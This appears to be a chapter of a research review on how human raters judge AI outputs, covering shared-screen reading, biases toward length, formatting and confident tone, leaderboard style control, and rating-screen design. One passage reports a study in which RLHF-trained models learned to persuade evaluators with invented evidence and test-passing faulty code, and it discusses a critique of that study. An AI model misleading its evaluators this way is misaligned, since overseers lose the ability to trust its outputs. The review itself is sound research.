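Another pair was a married couple in the same room, with the husband at the controls. The wife asked him aloud whether the AI was playing for the hotdogs or for the cats. He deleted a first attempt in the chat box and instead asked the AI who it wanted to be the winner. She objected quietly that this wasn't the correct question, but they both watched the screen for the reply.

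It began with a statement that Pythia, as an AI, had no preferences. The game's aim, according to the next statement, was to observe how the AI-controlled cat emojis got better at avoiding hotdogs over many generations, not to find a winner.

The couple looked at this answer for about seven seconds. The wife then quickly read out nine of its 46 words, about the cat emojis, the AI that controlled them and their improving ability, and concluded, "so AI plays for cats." Those nine words were the only ones each could be sure the other had taken in, and she used them as evidence for her conclusion. The denial of preferences, which came first on the screen, did not come up in the conversation.

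Her husband said nothing and turned his attention away from the chat. Klowait and colleagues see the conclusion as a joint product of the wife's question, the husband's typing and the chatbot's answer. That seems a fair description of how the conclusion came about, but the husband's silence isn't evidence that he agreed with it.

The wife's conclusion is also more reasonable than it sounds. She had asked which side the AI was on, and an AI that controls the cats and gets better at keeping them alive is, in a sense, on their side. The conclusion is wrong only if "the AI" means Pythia, and Klowait and colleagues found no clear sign that the couple distinguished the chatbot from the simulation. The reading was certainly selective, but it is doubtful that it was a misreading.

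Someone who read only the chat log would misunderstand what happened. The log would contain the husband's question and an answer that declines to pick a side, but not the question the wife was trying to settle or the answer she reached. Stored transcripts are incomplete in the same way whenever people discuss an output aloud and type only part of what they say.

### A test built around the reset button

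Zoe and Ali believed that pressing reset locked in the slider values and began a proper trial. It actually returned every slider to its default and restarted the simulation. To get around this, Ali had proposed about ten minutes earlier that they put the sliders back as quickly as possible after each reset, then watch the score.

When Zoe suggested a population size of about fifty, Ali moved the pointer to the sliders before Zoe had finished speaking. After changing the value, Ali moved the pointer toward the reset button and only then asked whether to press it. By then, the pointer had made resetting look like the obvious next step. Zoe said yes. Ali said they could wait instead, moving the pointer as she spoke, but they went ahead with the reset. Ali then set the four sliders one after another, naming the values aloud.

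Almost as soon as she had finished, Ali said "Oh" and added that this should work. Zoe said, "Now it works." Nothing on the screen had visibly changed yet. Klowait and colleagues conclude that the women were confirming that they had carried out the procedure correctly, since there was no result to confirm.

They misunderstood the button, but their procedure may still have been of some use. Reset does restart the simulation, so by restoring their values within seconds they probably got something close to a fresh run with the settings they wanted. The danger is that a partner's confirmation sounds like a result. After Zoe said "now it works", they could easily both have come to remember seeing it work.

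Participants in several other sessions were even more mistaken. They moved the mouse or pressed the arrow keys to "instruct" the cats, saw the cats move, and concluded that they could train them this way, but the cats were moving on their own. To discover this, a pair would have had to leave the mouse and keyboard alone for a while and watch, which they had little reason to do while they believed they were controlling the cats.

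Raters who work together could develop similar rules of thumb. Two people might come to treat an answer with links in it as one that someone has checked, and each new answer with links would then seem to confirm the rule. Talking would help if one of them asked how they knew, but it could equally make both of them more confident. (Experiments on whether discussion improves labels give a better idea of which happens more often.)

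### A partner in conversation or a document on the screen

The speed of the chatbot affects how people treat it. In a later study of video recordings, *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, Klowait and Erofeeva (2026) found that people switch between two attitudes to ChatGPT and similar systems. Sometimes they treat the chatbot as a humanlike partner whose turn it is to speak, and sometimes they treat its output as a fixed document they can consult whenever they like. In a draft of the same work, *Nonhuman Situational Enmeshment*, Erofeeva and Klowait (2025) criticized the standard chat interface for cutting interaction into separate messages, which leaves out much of what people do to make sense of the exchange.

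Within a minute, the married couple waited for Pythia's reply as they might have waited for a person's, and then the wife searched it for a usable line, as one might search a manual. Earlier research on robots describes comparable switches. Mlynář and colleagues report that Morana Alač showed through people's touch and posture that they treat a robot both as a thing and as an agent, and that Florian Muhle found that people who run into trouble with a machine often stop talking to it and start talking about it.

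In most preference comparisons, the rater reads two finished answers and usually can't ask a follow-up question. Waiting matters more when people judge a model while it is running, as visitors to a public voting page do, or as an overseer does when an agent takes several minutes to complete a step. Wes missed the arrival of an answer he had asked for because he had found something else to do while he waited. A longer wait would presumably make this more likely, but none of these studies varied the waiting time.

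### What changes when the readers are experts with a form to fill in

Researchers have also studied professionals looking at images together. *Rediscovering radiology* (Rystedt, Ivarsson and colleagues, 2011) uses ethnomethodology and Goodwin's idea of professional vision to study radiologists working with new imaging technology. Before her work on robots, Alač studied how neuroscientists use gestures to make sense of brain scans on a computer screen. Like raters, radiologists have training, shared categories and a finding to record at the end. But a biopsy or an operation can later show that a radiologist's reading was wrong, and preference raters have no such check.

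Pointing also works differently for images and text. When a radiologist circles a shadow with a finger, a colleague can look at it immediately, though they may not understand it. Someone shown a line of text by another rater still has to read it, and may need the two lines before it to make sense of it. Reading aloud solves this problem because both people get the same words at the same speed. But reading a whole answer aloud is too slow, so someone has to choose which words to read, and that choice can settle the matter, as it did with the nine words about cats.

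That much should carry over to raters at a shared screen. They would also share one pointer and one scrollbar while reading at different speeds, which causes the same practical problems for hobbyists and professionals. In the pair of answers about beef patties, one answer described mayonnaise as a weapon. One rater might read that remark aloud, both would probably laugh, and they might well agree to choose the other answer without going back to the rest of the text. A lone reader could also stop early, but here one rater's reaction would have stopped both from reading further.

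The effect of having to assign a label is harder to predict. Goodwin's students looked closely at the color of a speck of dirt because they had to record it on a form, which shows that a form can direct attention. A pair with five criteria to fill in might therefore return to parts of an answer that Wes and Dan would have skipped, or they might stop as soon as they had something plausible to enter in each box. Klowait's recordings can't settle which is more likely, because the participants never had to commit themselves to anything. The participants also had only one answer in front of them, so the recordings don't show how a pair would go back and forth between two texts, as lone raters do.

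### What a handful of fragments can establish

Almost no research in this tradition deals with rating. Mlynář and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, published between 1994 and 2022, of how people interact with AI or with machines that pass for it. Of these, 27 looked at robots, 13 at voice interfaces, nine at on-screen virtual characters and only two at chatbots. The people studied were playing games, making phone calls, visiting museums or talking to a smart speaker at home. The review lists no setting or activity in which people rate or label model outputs.

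Their search method explains part of the gap. They looked for machines in a social role that people normally fill, such as a tutor or the other party on a phone call, and a person comparing two stored texts isn't talking to anyone. Their last search was on 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so they would have missed the studies that followed. They also discuss work outside their main collection, including a 1993 study by Lucy Suchman and Randall Trigg of two AI researchers talking through a problem. That study is closer to professional work on AI, but the researchers were designing a system and had no outputs to judge.

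A more general objection is that Klowait and colleagues chose the three fragments they printed, and anyone with 29 recorded sessions can find three striking moments. They say the fragments reflect the wider dataset and illustrate recurring patterns, but they give no counts. Suppose exactly one of the six online sessions had contained a moment like "AI plays for cats," and the six were a random sample of such sessions. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of sessions with such a moment would run from under 1% to 64%. The real uncertainty is greater because the researchers chose the clips for their interest. Goodwin admits to a version of this problem in his own work. He marks up his transcripts and video stills so that readers see the events that matter to his argument, which is the same highlighting he describes in archaeologists and lawyers.

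In a data session, a group can catch a wrong transcription or an overconfident interpretation, but this doesn't help with errors in selecting the clip, because everyone is looking at a clip that somebody has already chosen. The members also reach agreement by talking, which isn't the kind of agreement that a kappa measures.

Analysts reply that they aren't estimating frequencies. Mlynář and colleagues cite the conversation analyst Emanuel Schegloff, who argued that even a single episode can add to a systematic understanding of social life. Rudaz and colleagues concede more than most analysts do. They say that their collection is too small to show precisely how common a practice is, and that another voice agent might have behaved differently. They claim to have found a condition that must hold for a practice to be possible. The volunteer could help find the stain by reacting, unprompted, to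 whatever came into the camera's view. An assistant that speaks only when spoken to can't help in that way, whether such help is common or rare.

This is a good reply, but to a narrower question than a rating project would usually ask. By the same reasoning, a partner can tell from mumbling how far someone has read only if the mumbling is audible, and a spoken "right there" works only if both people see the same thing at the same moment. Moving raters from one monitor to separate screens and a text chat therefore takes these methods away, which is clear without statistics. Three fragments can't show whether the labels get worse as a result, because that is a question about frequency and accuracy. Klowait and colleagues could start by counting, across all 29 sessions, how often a pair accepted a conclusion that the text on the screen contradicted, but a similar count for raters would require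 filming them first.

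## How length, formatting and tone sway raters

A rater notices an answer's length, layout and tone almost at once, but checking a single fact may take minutes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, argue that raters look for shortcuts and so rely more on surface features than on anything that takes effort to check. Most tests of this idea involve crowdworkers or visitors to public voting sites, though the best experiment on length used practicing lawyers.

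### Longer answers

A hurried reader might reasonably take length as a sign of thoroughness, since a longer answer has room for more facts, examples and warnings, but padding makes an answer look thorough too. A rater who skips the ending, as many of de Langis's crowdworkers did, may also credit an answer for text they haven't read.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, looked for the effect in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. That was the largest effect they measured, ahead of relevance to the prompt (3.69 points) and lists and headings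 (1.93). It is still modest, since a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart.

Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. Nobody checked the facts, so they may have been right.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attorneys compared pairs of legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) and said which they preferred. They chose the better draft 66.9% of the time. The better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer draft would have picked the better one far more often than the attorneys did.

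In a follow-up, the researchers kept each excellent draft and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent draft by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent memo had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had to be about 2,000. Twelve of the attorneys then judged the revised versions of pairs they had already seen. Across 300 judgments, their preference for the excellent draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 11 to 41 percentage points.

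Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. Suppose length adds $L$ points to the excellent draft's win rate when it is longer and takes away the same $L$ when it is shorter, while everything else about the draft adds $Q$ points both times:

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

Then $L$ is 13.3 and $Q$ is 7.0. About two thirds of the excellent draft's original lead was associated with its length, and at equal lengths it would win only 57% of the time.

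The attorneys may have had good reason to change their minds. A model that has to write 2,000 words may add useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a bias toward length from a response to better content. The attorneys may also have been inconsistent from one occasion to the next, and apparently nobody judged the unchanged pairs twice for comparison. But random inconsistency would pull the preference toward 50%, not below it.

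In the original pairs, attorneys picked the better draft about as often when it was a little longer as when it was more than 900 words longer. They may have been responding only to which draft was longer and not to by how much, as people might if they use length to settle a choice they find difficult.

Raters' preference for longer answers also affects training. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, a 2026 paper on shortening the answers of models that read images, describes an earlier experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained chat models with a reward based only on answer length. This reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF normally brings. The reward model had learned from raters' choices that longer answers tend to win, so writing more was an easy way to raise the score.

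### Style control on public leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards fit a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes between anonymous answers, which gives each chatbot a score. Because the visitors have no guidelines, a chatbot could climb the ranking by writing long, handsome answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site Chatbot Arena described a correction called style control, which adds a term for differences in style:

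$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)$$

Here $z$ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters give to that difference. Suppose A's answers are slightly worse and score 0.2 below B's. At equal length, A should win $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45%, of comparisons. If A's answers are longer and the extra length adds 0.5 to A's score, A wins $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, and an ordinary leaderboard ranks it above B.

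The 57% win rate alone isn't enough to show that length is responsible, because a model that was better by 0.3 and wrote answers of ordinary length would win just as often. But A's answers aren't always longer, so its win rates at different lengths can be compared. If A wins 45% of the time when the two answers are equally long and 57% when its own is much longer, the difference shows how much length helps. The regression makes such comparisons across all pairs of models at once, so it can estimate one weight for length and a separate score for each model.

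LMSYS controlled for length, headers, bold type and lists. It measured each difference between two answers relative to their combined total, because 20 extra tokens (pieces of words) matter more beside a 20-token answer than beside a 500-token one. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. If the unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of the time against an answer from an equally good model. The weights for lists, headers and bold were all about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for long answers, which tend to contain them.

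The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th. Newer models have replaced all three, but the method has spread. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, after LMArena noticed that recent models wrote more emotionally. Scale AI's 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* controls for length, formatting and loading time, since voters might penalize a model for answering slowly.

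Style control relies on observational votes, a serious weakness that LMSYS acknowledges. When a model works through a math problem step by step, its answer gets longer and is also more likely to be right. If 0.3 of the 0.5 in the example comes from useful working of this kind, A's answers as people receive them are better than B's by 0.1, but the adjusted score still places A 0.2 below B. A style-controlled ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same style, and it can lower a model's score for extra text that helped the reader.

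### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting makes an answer easier to scan, and psychologists have found that people tend to think better of a message that is easy to read, whatever it contains. Bold type may also draw a rater's attention to a few phrases, and if those look right, the rater may only skim the rest.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) draws its evidence about people from 49,865 votes on Chatbot Arena. Voters favored answers with lists, bold type and exclamation marks, but not emojis or links. Preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, so these figures alone can't separate the effect of formatting from that of length.

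Zhang and colleagues also built a better test. They took answers that contained a feature, such as bold type, and removed it without changing anything else, which gave them 200 matched pairs for each feature. A judge unaffected by formatting would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. The researchers tested these pairs only on GPT-4 and reward models, not on people. The human votes suggest that people have weaker preferences for formatting and none for emojis, so the 89.5% isn't a good estimate for people.

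*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a newer study that was also not an experiment, analyzed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French voting site. When the user had sent only one message, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type had 30.1% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 57%. After two or more messages, the odds were 7.4% higher, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52%. In another version of the analysis, presumably one that also included length and vocabulary, both increases in odds were roughly half as large.

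People who keep chatting may pay more attention to the content. They may also ask different sorts of questions from people who leave after one answer, and the researchers warn against concluding that a longer conversation makes people give less weight to formatting.

Even a weak preference among raters could matter, because reward models pick up formatting easily. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 71,600 comparisons, after removing all examples that contained lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the list version won, or 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs in which the bold version won raised the model's preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. However, the formatted version won in every added pair, and real raters would never be so consistent.

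### A confident tone

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, because someone who knows a subject usually hesitates less. Confidence is a much less reliable sign in a language model, which can write "certainly" before a false statement as easily as before a true one.

Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding hidden instructions to the prompts. One instruction was to answer in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more were to use simple or complex language. The models wrote 1,500 outputs in all, made up of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored each output for overall quality, and a second group marked errors such as false statements, contradictions and repetition. A third group rated assertiveness and complexity, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had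 worked.

Tone might also change how many mistakes a model really makes. The researchers therefore checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error and used their results as an estimate of the truth. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They even marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any tone instruction, although the researchers had found fewer. (Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

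This is good evidence that tone distorted the crowdworkers' fact-checking, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers admit that they weren't neutral judges, and nothing suggests that their own checks of the outputs were blind. The cautious models refused to answer 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% normally. Leaving refusals out of the main analysis was reasonable, but the remaining cautious answers may therefore be to easier prompts.

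Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but the reason is unclear. Crowdworkers may have liked answers more for sounding assertive, or good answers may have seemed more assertive to them.

The same paper shows how an overall impression affects particular judgments. Some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Once they had decided that an answer was bad, they seem to have expected it to be false as well.

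All of these outputs came from 2023 models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. *Mind the Style* (2026) tested tone more recently, with one group using a friendly chatbot and another using a direct one. The groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness (6.16 for friendly and 5.98 for direct) and preference (3.79 and 3.94), and neither difference was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Hosking and colleagues, because a chatbot's friendliness or directness doesn't determine how hesitant or accurate it is. The participants were also chatbot users rather than raters looking for errors. But the result does suggest that warmth alone may have little effect when people have no second answer to compare it with.

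### Fluent answers that are wrong

Raters who read the language well can spot a grammatical mistake, but to spot a wrong date they have to know the subject or look it up. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

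Grammar has since become a less useful clue. Hosking and colleagues found fluency errors in under 1% of outputs, too few to measurably affect quality scores. When every answer reads smoothly, raters can't use awkward wording as a warning that something else is wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model on human judgments makes its wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the story, but its roughly 5,000 tokens would take most people a quarter of an hour to read, so they relied heavily on the model's argument. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether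 a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before and after RLHF |
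|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on similar questions | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks, but people approved their work more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't being lazy.

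The evaluators' comments suggest what misled them. The original model's arguments sometimes supported one answer and then concluded in favor of the other. The trained model's arguments consistently supported one answer with quotations and statistics, some of them invented. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on running tests, and the faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

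Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the training code, which they describe in a post on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models got no story at all, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. When the three fixed these problems for the second row's set-up and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen told them that human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't had the full story either. Chandna and his colleagues reply that those judges had other help and that the paper never mentions this choice.

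Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, because a model that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to sound convincing. But the critics didn't repeat the human study, and the faults in the code don't change how the evaluators behaved. These were experienced readers with money at stake, and they approved about two thirds of the wrong answers when a consistent argument came with them. It's unclear which feature persuaded them, because the training changed the evidence, the logic and the wording together.

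### When a preference is a bias

People may be right to prefer fuller, better organized answers. Someone following a recipe needs the steps in order, and an extra example can save a second question. Chen and colleagues found some support for this in PRISM participants' comments. At least 24% had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings, so the ratings partly reflect what people want. However, the link was weak, and most people's ratings still rose with length.

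Coyne's distinction between kinds of rating project applies here too. A preference for bold type is part of what a project should measure if its purpose is to learn what people like, but it shouldn't affect raters' choices when they are supposed to say which answer is correct.

An experimenter can test whether formatting causes a preference by showing people the same words with and without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with language models. If people choose the formatted version more often, the formatting must be the reason. They may still be right to choose it, because it might be quicker to use. Length is harder to isolate, since longer text nearly always says more, but an experimenter could pad an answer with repetition. A preference for the padded version would be hard to defend.

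Showing that people make mistakes requires a known right answer. Wen and colleagues had one, and Hosking and colleagues approximated one with their own checks. A stronger experiment would take correct and incorrect answers and present each in two tones. Suppose it gave these invented results:

| | Cautious tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters approve correct answers** | 80% | 90% |
| **Raters approve wrong answers** | 30% | 50% |

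The confident tone raises approval of both correct and wrong answers, but it raises approval of wrong answers more. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40, so raters have become worse at telling them apart. If approval had risen by ten points in both rows, the gap would have stayed at 50, and a project could largely have corrected for the tone by asking raters to be stricter.

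## How the questions and controls on the screen change the label

A rating screen is a short questionnaire, and survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a questionnaire change the answers. People respond differently when asked whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should allow them. Most preference comparisons ask for an opinion, and *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which cites the cigarette example, adds that questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts.

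To find out how the screen affects the label, a researcher has to keep the text the same and change only the questions and controls around it. Most researchers who have tried this used crowdworkers.

### Tick boxes or separate questions

Kern and colleagues used 3,000 English tweets. The tweets were written by people, not a model, but the task was a common one for raters, who marked each text as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In late 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers in the United States to one of five screen designs, and each worker labeled up to 50 tweets. Under each design, three raters labeled each tweet. Everyone read the same definitions.

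| Screen design | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

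Raters looking at the same tweets applied a quarter more hate speech labels with one screen design than with another. They applied the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language with the single-screen design, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

An empty tick box counts as a "no" even if the rater never considered it, whereas a separate screen makes the rater answer. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on. The hate speech box came first, so skipping the second box should mainly have reduced the offensive language labels, and those did fall more than the hate speech labels. But hate speech labels were also at their lowest, so some raters probably treated the two labels as alternatives when they saw them together. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations and regret not testing the boxes in reverse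 order.

Among raters who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, those who got a label in the second round used it less often than those who got it in the first. By the second round, raters may have been tired, or may have remembered a tweet and felt they had already dealt with it.

The small differences deserve less trust than the large ones. For the 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two designs with two screens per tweet, the paper reports a t-statistic of 5.93, where about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. A simple calculation that treats all 18,000 or so labels as independent gives about 2, and accounting for each rater having supplied dozens of labels would normally lower the statistic. The direction of the effects isn't dependable either. An earlier experiment by Beck and other members of the group had the opposite result, with raters marking 40.0%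 of tweets as offensive on a single screen and only 35.4% or 33.8% on two, depending on the order.

Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on the labels from each design. They tested each copy on labels from all five designs combined. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77.2% after training on the single-screen labels and 79.2% to 80.2% after training on labels from the other designs. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, presents this as a gain of two percentage points just from changing the form. But four fifths of the test labels came from designs that asked about each label separately, which puts the single-screen copy at a disadvantage, so the gain doesn't show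 that separate questions make raters more accurate.

It's also unclear how much of the disagreement between designs came from the screens. The majority labels for hate speech agreed only moderately between designs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60, but nobody ran the same design twice with new raters. Two groups of three people will disagree on some tweets even when they use the same screen.

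The Estonian students who compared chatbots judged five criteria on one screen. Each criterion had its own choice of A, B or tie, so a blank couldn't be mistaken for an answer. One judgment could still have affected the next, as when Hosking's crowdworkers found more factual errors in answers they had marked as irrelevant. Putting each criterion on its own screen might weaken that influence, but the tweet experiment doesn't test this.

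### Scoring each answer or choosing between two

Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) collected both scores and choices for the same 500 pairs of answers, written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the two answers together and picked the better one or "equal." The researchers combined the judgments of three workers for each format, then converted the scores into choices, so that an answer scored 5 beats one scored 4.

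| | Workers chose "equal" | Workers chose answer 1 | Workers chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Answer 1 scored higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Answer 2 scored higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem. Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in only 14.2% did the formats pick opposite winners. Scores tie easily because about 80% of them were above 4, so most answers received one of only three values.

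A bigger problem is that different people did the two tasks, so the mismatches may come from the people rather than the format. In the same paper, agreement between one worker and the combined choices of three others who did the same task was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal." Scoring the table above the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. Workers using different formats agreed about as well as workers using the same one. The format may still matter somewhat, because the table compares two groups of three, which should agree better than a single worker and a group of three. But most of the 60% mismatch looks like ordinary disagreement between raters.

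Bansal and colleagues also tried showing raters two answers together and asking for a score for each. In 58% of comparisons, these scores implied a different preference from the scores collected separately on the same scale. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see both answers. That is plausible, since raters can then compare the answers with each other instead of judging each against a standard in their heads. Repeating the separate scoring with new workers would have shown how many preferences change even when the format stays the same.

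The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, then had each pick the best of 64 answers to 553 new prompts. Human workers compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When the workers made choices, Alpaca's own answers won 33.9% of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39.2%, and the choice-trained model's picks 45.1%. When the workers gave scores, the score-trained model's picks gained 5 points over Alpaca and the choice-trained model's gained 4.3, too small a difference to matter with so few prompts. A developer would therefore have had reason to prefer the choice-trained model only if the workers had made choices.

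### What came before, and what was on the left

A rater's judgment of one item can depend on the item before it. Eckman and colleagues summarize a 2024 study by Beck and others, which found that the order in which raters see items affects their labels. Survey researchers distinguish assimilation, in which a judgment moves toward the previous item, from contrast, in which it moves away. With contrast, a mediocre answer might get a 5 out of 7 after three terrible answers and a 3 after three excellent ones. Fatigue can also lower label quality toward the end of a session.

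Eckman and colleagues recommend giving each rater the items in a different random order. This keeps the order from always helping or hurting the same items, though it doesn't correct any individual label. With a fixed order, every rater might score a mediocre answer too high because of its position, and the mistake would be hard to notice because they agree.

The order of the two answers within a comparison seems to matter less to people, at least in PreferRead, where raters favored neither side. It can matter much more to language models. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if it picked a different answer the second time. This happened for 47.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random choice. They describe the ties as hedging, but the model had no way to hedge because their instructions allowed it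 to name only one answer or the other. These results from an old model aren't evidence about human raters, but they are a good reason not to use an AI judge to test a screen meant for people.

### Keeping the source hidden at first

Some screens show information in stages. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), Rashkin and colleagues studied whether a source document supported a model's text. Their interface hid the source while raters judged whether the text was interpretable, meaning they could understand its claims.

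Suppose the model writes, "She won it twice before retiring." A reader can't tell who won what. A rater who has just read an article about a tennis champion could fill in the missing details without noticing and mark the sentence as clear. Hiding the article prevents this, but the rater might guess at a meaning and stick to it after seeing the article.

An experimenter could measure the effect of hiding the source by showing it from the start to a random half of the raters and comparing how many sentences each half called interpretable. But raters may make little use of a source even when they can see it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could consult the whole story but relied mostly on the model's argument.

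### Standards that change during the work

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) noticed another effect of order while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for model outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often work out their criteria by grading. As they see more outputs, they redefine existing criteria and add or drop others, which the researchers call criteria drift.

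Nine professionals who had built products with language models tried EvalGen over Zoom, thinking aloud for up to 40 minutes. They reviewed outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had been told to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each person or thing in one sentence and ignore hashtags. The participants chose criteria, which EvalGen could suggest, and marked outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selected the automatic checks that best matched their marks.

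Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. One of them did so because it seemed to need the least thinking, but while grading found rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had started with the criteria said afterward that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Even those who graded first kept refining their criteria, and several participants went back to change earlier grades.

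Suppose a developer approves an output that describes a singer as "an artist." Ten outputs later, after seeing much fuller descriptions, the developer decides that a description must say what someone is known for, so the first output now fails.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. Nine people working on one task can't establish such a general claim, but it fits the case of Goodwin's archaeology student, who knew what a change in slope was but became unsure when she had to find one in the dirt. The participants were also free to decide what counted as good, whereas most raters are hired to apply someone else's guidelines. A hired rater's standards can drift too, but then the rater is departing from the instructions.

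EvalGen had arrows for returning to earlier outputs, but the PreferRead screen didn't let raters go back, so if their standards changed, their early labels stayed the same. A project without a back button can reduce this problem by having raters judge some practice items and then revising the guidelines before keeping any labels. It could also repeat a few early items at the end to see whether raters label them differently.

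Asking for one overall mark per output made drift in participants' criteria harder to trace. Three of the nine participants found it difficult to keep all their criteria in mind and wanted to grade each one separately. Separate grades would have shown which criterion had changed, but would have taken several clicks per output instead of one.

### Does a changed answer mean there was no preference?

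Raters may also change their answers because they never had a view. In *Position*, first released in April 2026, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that much of what projects store as human preferences may not be preferences at all. They place responses on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about the person's values.

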